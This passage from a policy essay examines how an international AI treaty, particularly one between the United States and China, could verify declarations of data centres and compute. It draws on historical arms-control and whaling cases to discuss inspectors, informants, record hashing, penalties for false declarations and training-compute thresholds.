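These limits apply even when nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the seabed as one possible hiding place. It is unclear whether engineers could build underwater sites large enough to train leading models, and researchers had not seriously studied how to detect them when the paper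 was written.

A state that hired one of the few companies that have built data centres underwater would increase the number of people who could report the site. The same would happen if it hired builders, electricians and equipment suppliers for a site on land. Informants are especially valuable for finding undeclared sites because they can give inspectors an address, which inspectors can't get from a gap in the chip accounts.

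### Confidential or published declarations

Baker and colleagues would keep declarations confidential. This protects companies' secrets and may also lead to fuller reports, since a company has reason to write as little as possible if it expects competitors to read its declaration.

Publishing AI declarations would let outsiders compare the figures with trade records, satellite photographs and company accounts. It would also make accusations easier, because a government could point out a contradiction between two public documents without revealing anything its spies had learned.

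The older cases give little support to the idea that confidentiality makes a determined cheat more honest. Neither the Soviet Union's BWC forms nor North Korea's list of nuclear material was public, and both were false. Confidentiality did little to protect North Korea, because the IAEA's inspectors could take samples and report to a governing board.

Publishing declarations would have helped most where outsiders already had relevant knowledge, as they did about Sverdlovsk after Meselson's study. It would probably not have stopped the false whaling returns. Scientists had found strong evidence of cheating by 1965, but nobody was responsible for investigating it and no government could formally report another's breaches.

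Published discrepancies can also help a liar, as they apparently helped Iraq adjust its figures for growth medium. Publishing the tests carries a similar risk because cheats can prepare for them, but it also lets experts find flaws. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest publishing some details of the tests and keeping others secret.

A reasonable compromise would base access to each item on how sensitive it is. States could publish the locations and approximate sizes of their largest data centres, many of which are already known. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite photographs to identify sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. States could give the exact number of chips, and everything about the jobs they ran, only to the inspectors. The inspectors could then publish which questions each state had left unanswered and for how long, much as the OPCW counted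 its open issues with Syria.

Any party should also be able to demand an explanation from another through the inspecting body, and to do so confidentially if its evidence came from spies. The inspecting body would then at least know of the complaint, whereas the BWC's other members did not know about the private protests to Gorbachev.

### Inspectors, informants and records

The whaling observers whom Japan and the Soviet Union exchanged had commercial reasons to overlook violations. American and Chinese inspectors would be less likely to collude, but each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Baker and colleagues think states might trust a third party more readily, though such a body would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence resources. They mention a compromise in which a national inspection office employs citizens of other countries to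 conduct interviews.

The inspected side should not pay the inspectors, whoever employs them. The Soviet ministry did pay its whaling inspectors. Inspectors should also choose which sites to visit. The rules need to define where a site ends, so that officials cannot use legal boundaries to keep visitors out, as they did in Russia. For data centres, a site could include every building on the same power supply or network.

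Informants need protection and a safe person to tell, and the Soviet biologists who objected to the illegal whaling had neither. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring staff on relevant projects to regularly visit an office that the inspectors have secured. All visits would be the same length, so that the employer could not tell who had spoken. Employees would read the parts of the declaration about their own work and could report anything wrong. Even people who knew of no violation might notice that a project they had worked on was missing.

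An agreement could also offer informants rewards or asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported awarding about 600 million dollars to informants in 2023. Rewards may attract false accusations, so inspectors should pay only when other evidence confirms the story. A government could still send loyal employees or impostors to the interviews, although inspectors could check names against published research and test whether people knew what their jobs required. Employees could also be prosecuted as spies for speaking to a foreign inspector, so the agreement would have to require each country to make these conversations legal.

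Inspectors also need the original records, because they cannot rerun a job without its data. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running a large model, so privacy is a bigger obstacle than expense. To protect privacy, they suggest keeping the data in the owner's country, storing only a random sample, or deleting everything quickly, perhaps within days.

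Deleting records quickly protects users, but it would also help a cheat, as burning the whale passports helped the Soviet whaling ministry. Hashes could partly solve this problem. If inspectors kept a hash of the full records from the day of the declaration, a company or an informant who later produced those records could show that they were the originals. Inspectors could also catch a state that rewrote the records to fit new evidence, much as Iraq kept revising its count of biological warheads. However, a hash cannot recover deleted data or show that the original records were true.

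### What should follow a false declaration

Inspectors will often find something suspicious before they can prove a violation. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly severe responses. Inspectors would begin by asking for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. They could then focus on the suspicious site, demand more intrusive checks and, in an emergency, ask the state to switch off some of its declared chips while they investigated. Governments could also impose partial penalties, to stop a state from building up a serious violation through many ambiguous ones. The IAEA had few such intermediate steps when it suspected North Korea.

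Proven falsification under an agreement between the United States and China would be harder to punish, because both can veto UN Security Council resolutions, as the Soviet Union could under the BWC. Each could impose sanctions, tighten export controls or stop complying with the agreement. The last threat may be the strongest, but if one lie would end the agreement, a government that valued it would be tempted to say nothing about the lie, as the Norwegian whalers did in 1960.

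A state that corrects a figure before anyone has questioned it should face a smaller penalty than one that waits for inspectors to find the error. States must also be able to prove that a denial is true, which Iraq could not do in 2002 because it had destroyed its weapons in secret. Inspectors should therefore watch worn-out chips being destroyed before removing them from the accounts.

### Secrets, small clusters and delay

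Companies will probably object that inspectors will expose their secrets, as American drug companies feared after the Russian visits to Pfizer. Supporters of inspection reply that inspectors need only the answers to their questions, not the data itself. An agreed test can release a single yes or no, whereas a large model's weights may take up terabytes.

Checking declarations without exposing secrets depends on equipment that both sides trust, and most of it does not exist yet. A network tap might contain hidden spying equipment, so each side would have to take apart a random sample of the devices and watch the others being made. Inspectors who receive only a yes or no also have little to investigate when a result is unclear. More detail would help them, but a few kilobytes might be enough to reveal a valuable algorithm.

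Software also leaves little physical trace. Inspectors can look for the chips that run it, but this helps only if the forbidden work needs many of them. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would make training illegal above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. On the assumptions of the earlier example, a chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 1.26 × 10²² a year. A run of 10²⁷ operations would therefore take about 79,000 chips a full year, and a run of 10²⁴ would take about 79. A satellite could probably find a site with 79,000 chips, but 79 chips would fit in a shipping container.

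A high limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it will protect people for less time. As developers learn to reach the same ability with fewer operations, a fixed limit gradually stops covering the models it was meant to cover. If negotiators lower it to keep up, inspectors must look for smaller and smaller sites. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could control a given level of ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while others prepare defences against them.

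Any agreement might also come too late. Whaling nations took seventeen years to put foreign observers on their ships, and AI has changed greatly in much less time. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed one very soon, because inspections and registers do not require new technology. They also describe a secure processor, sealed in a casing with an existing AI chip, that engineers could probably design and test in less than two years.

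These estimates assume worldwide political will comparable to America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nothing that Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 suggests that such will exists. A state could also hide chips before the first count, as Iraq hid missiles in 1991. Delay matters more for some methods than others. Governments can start an informant programme at any time, but inspectors will find it much easier to follow a new chip from the factory than to find one that a company sold years ago.
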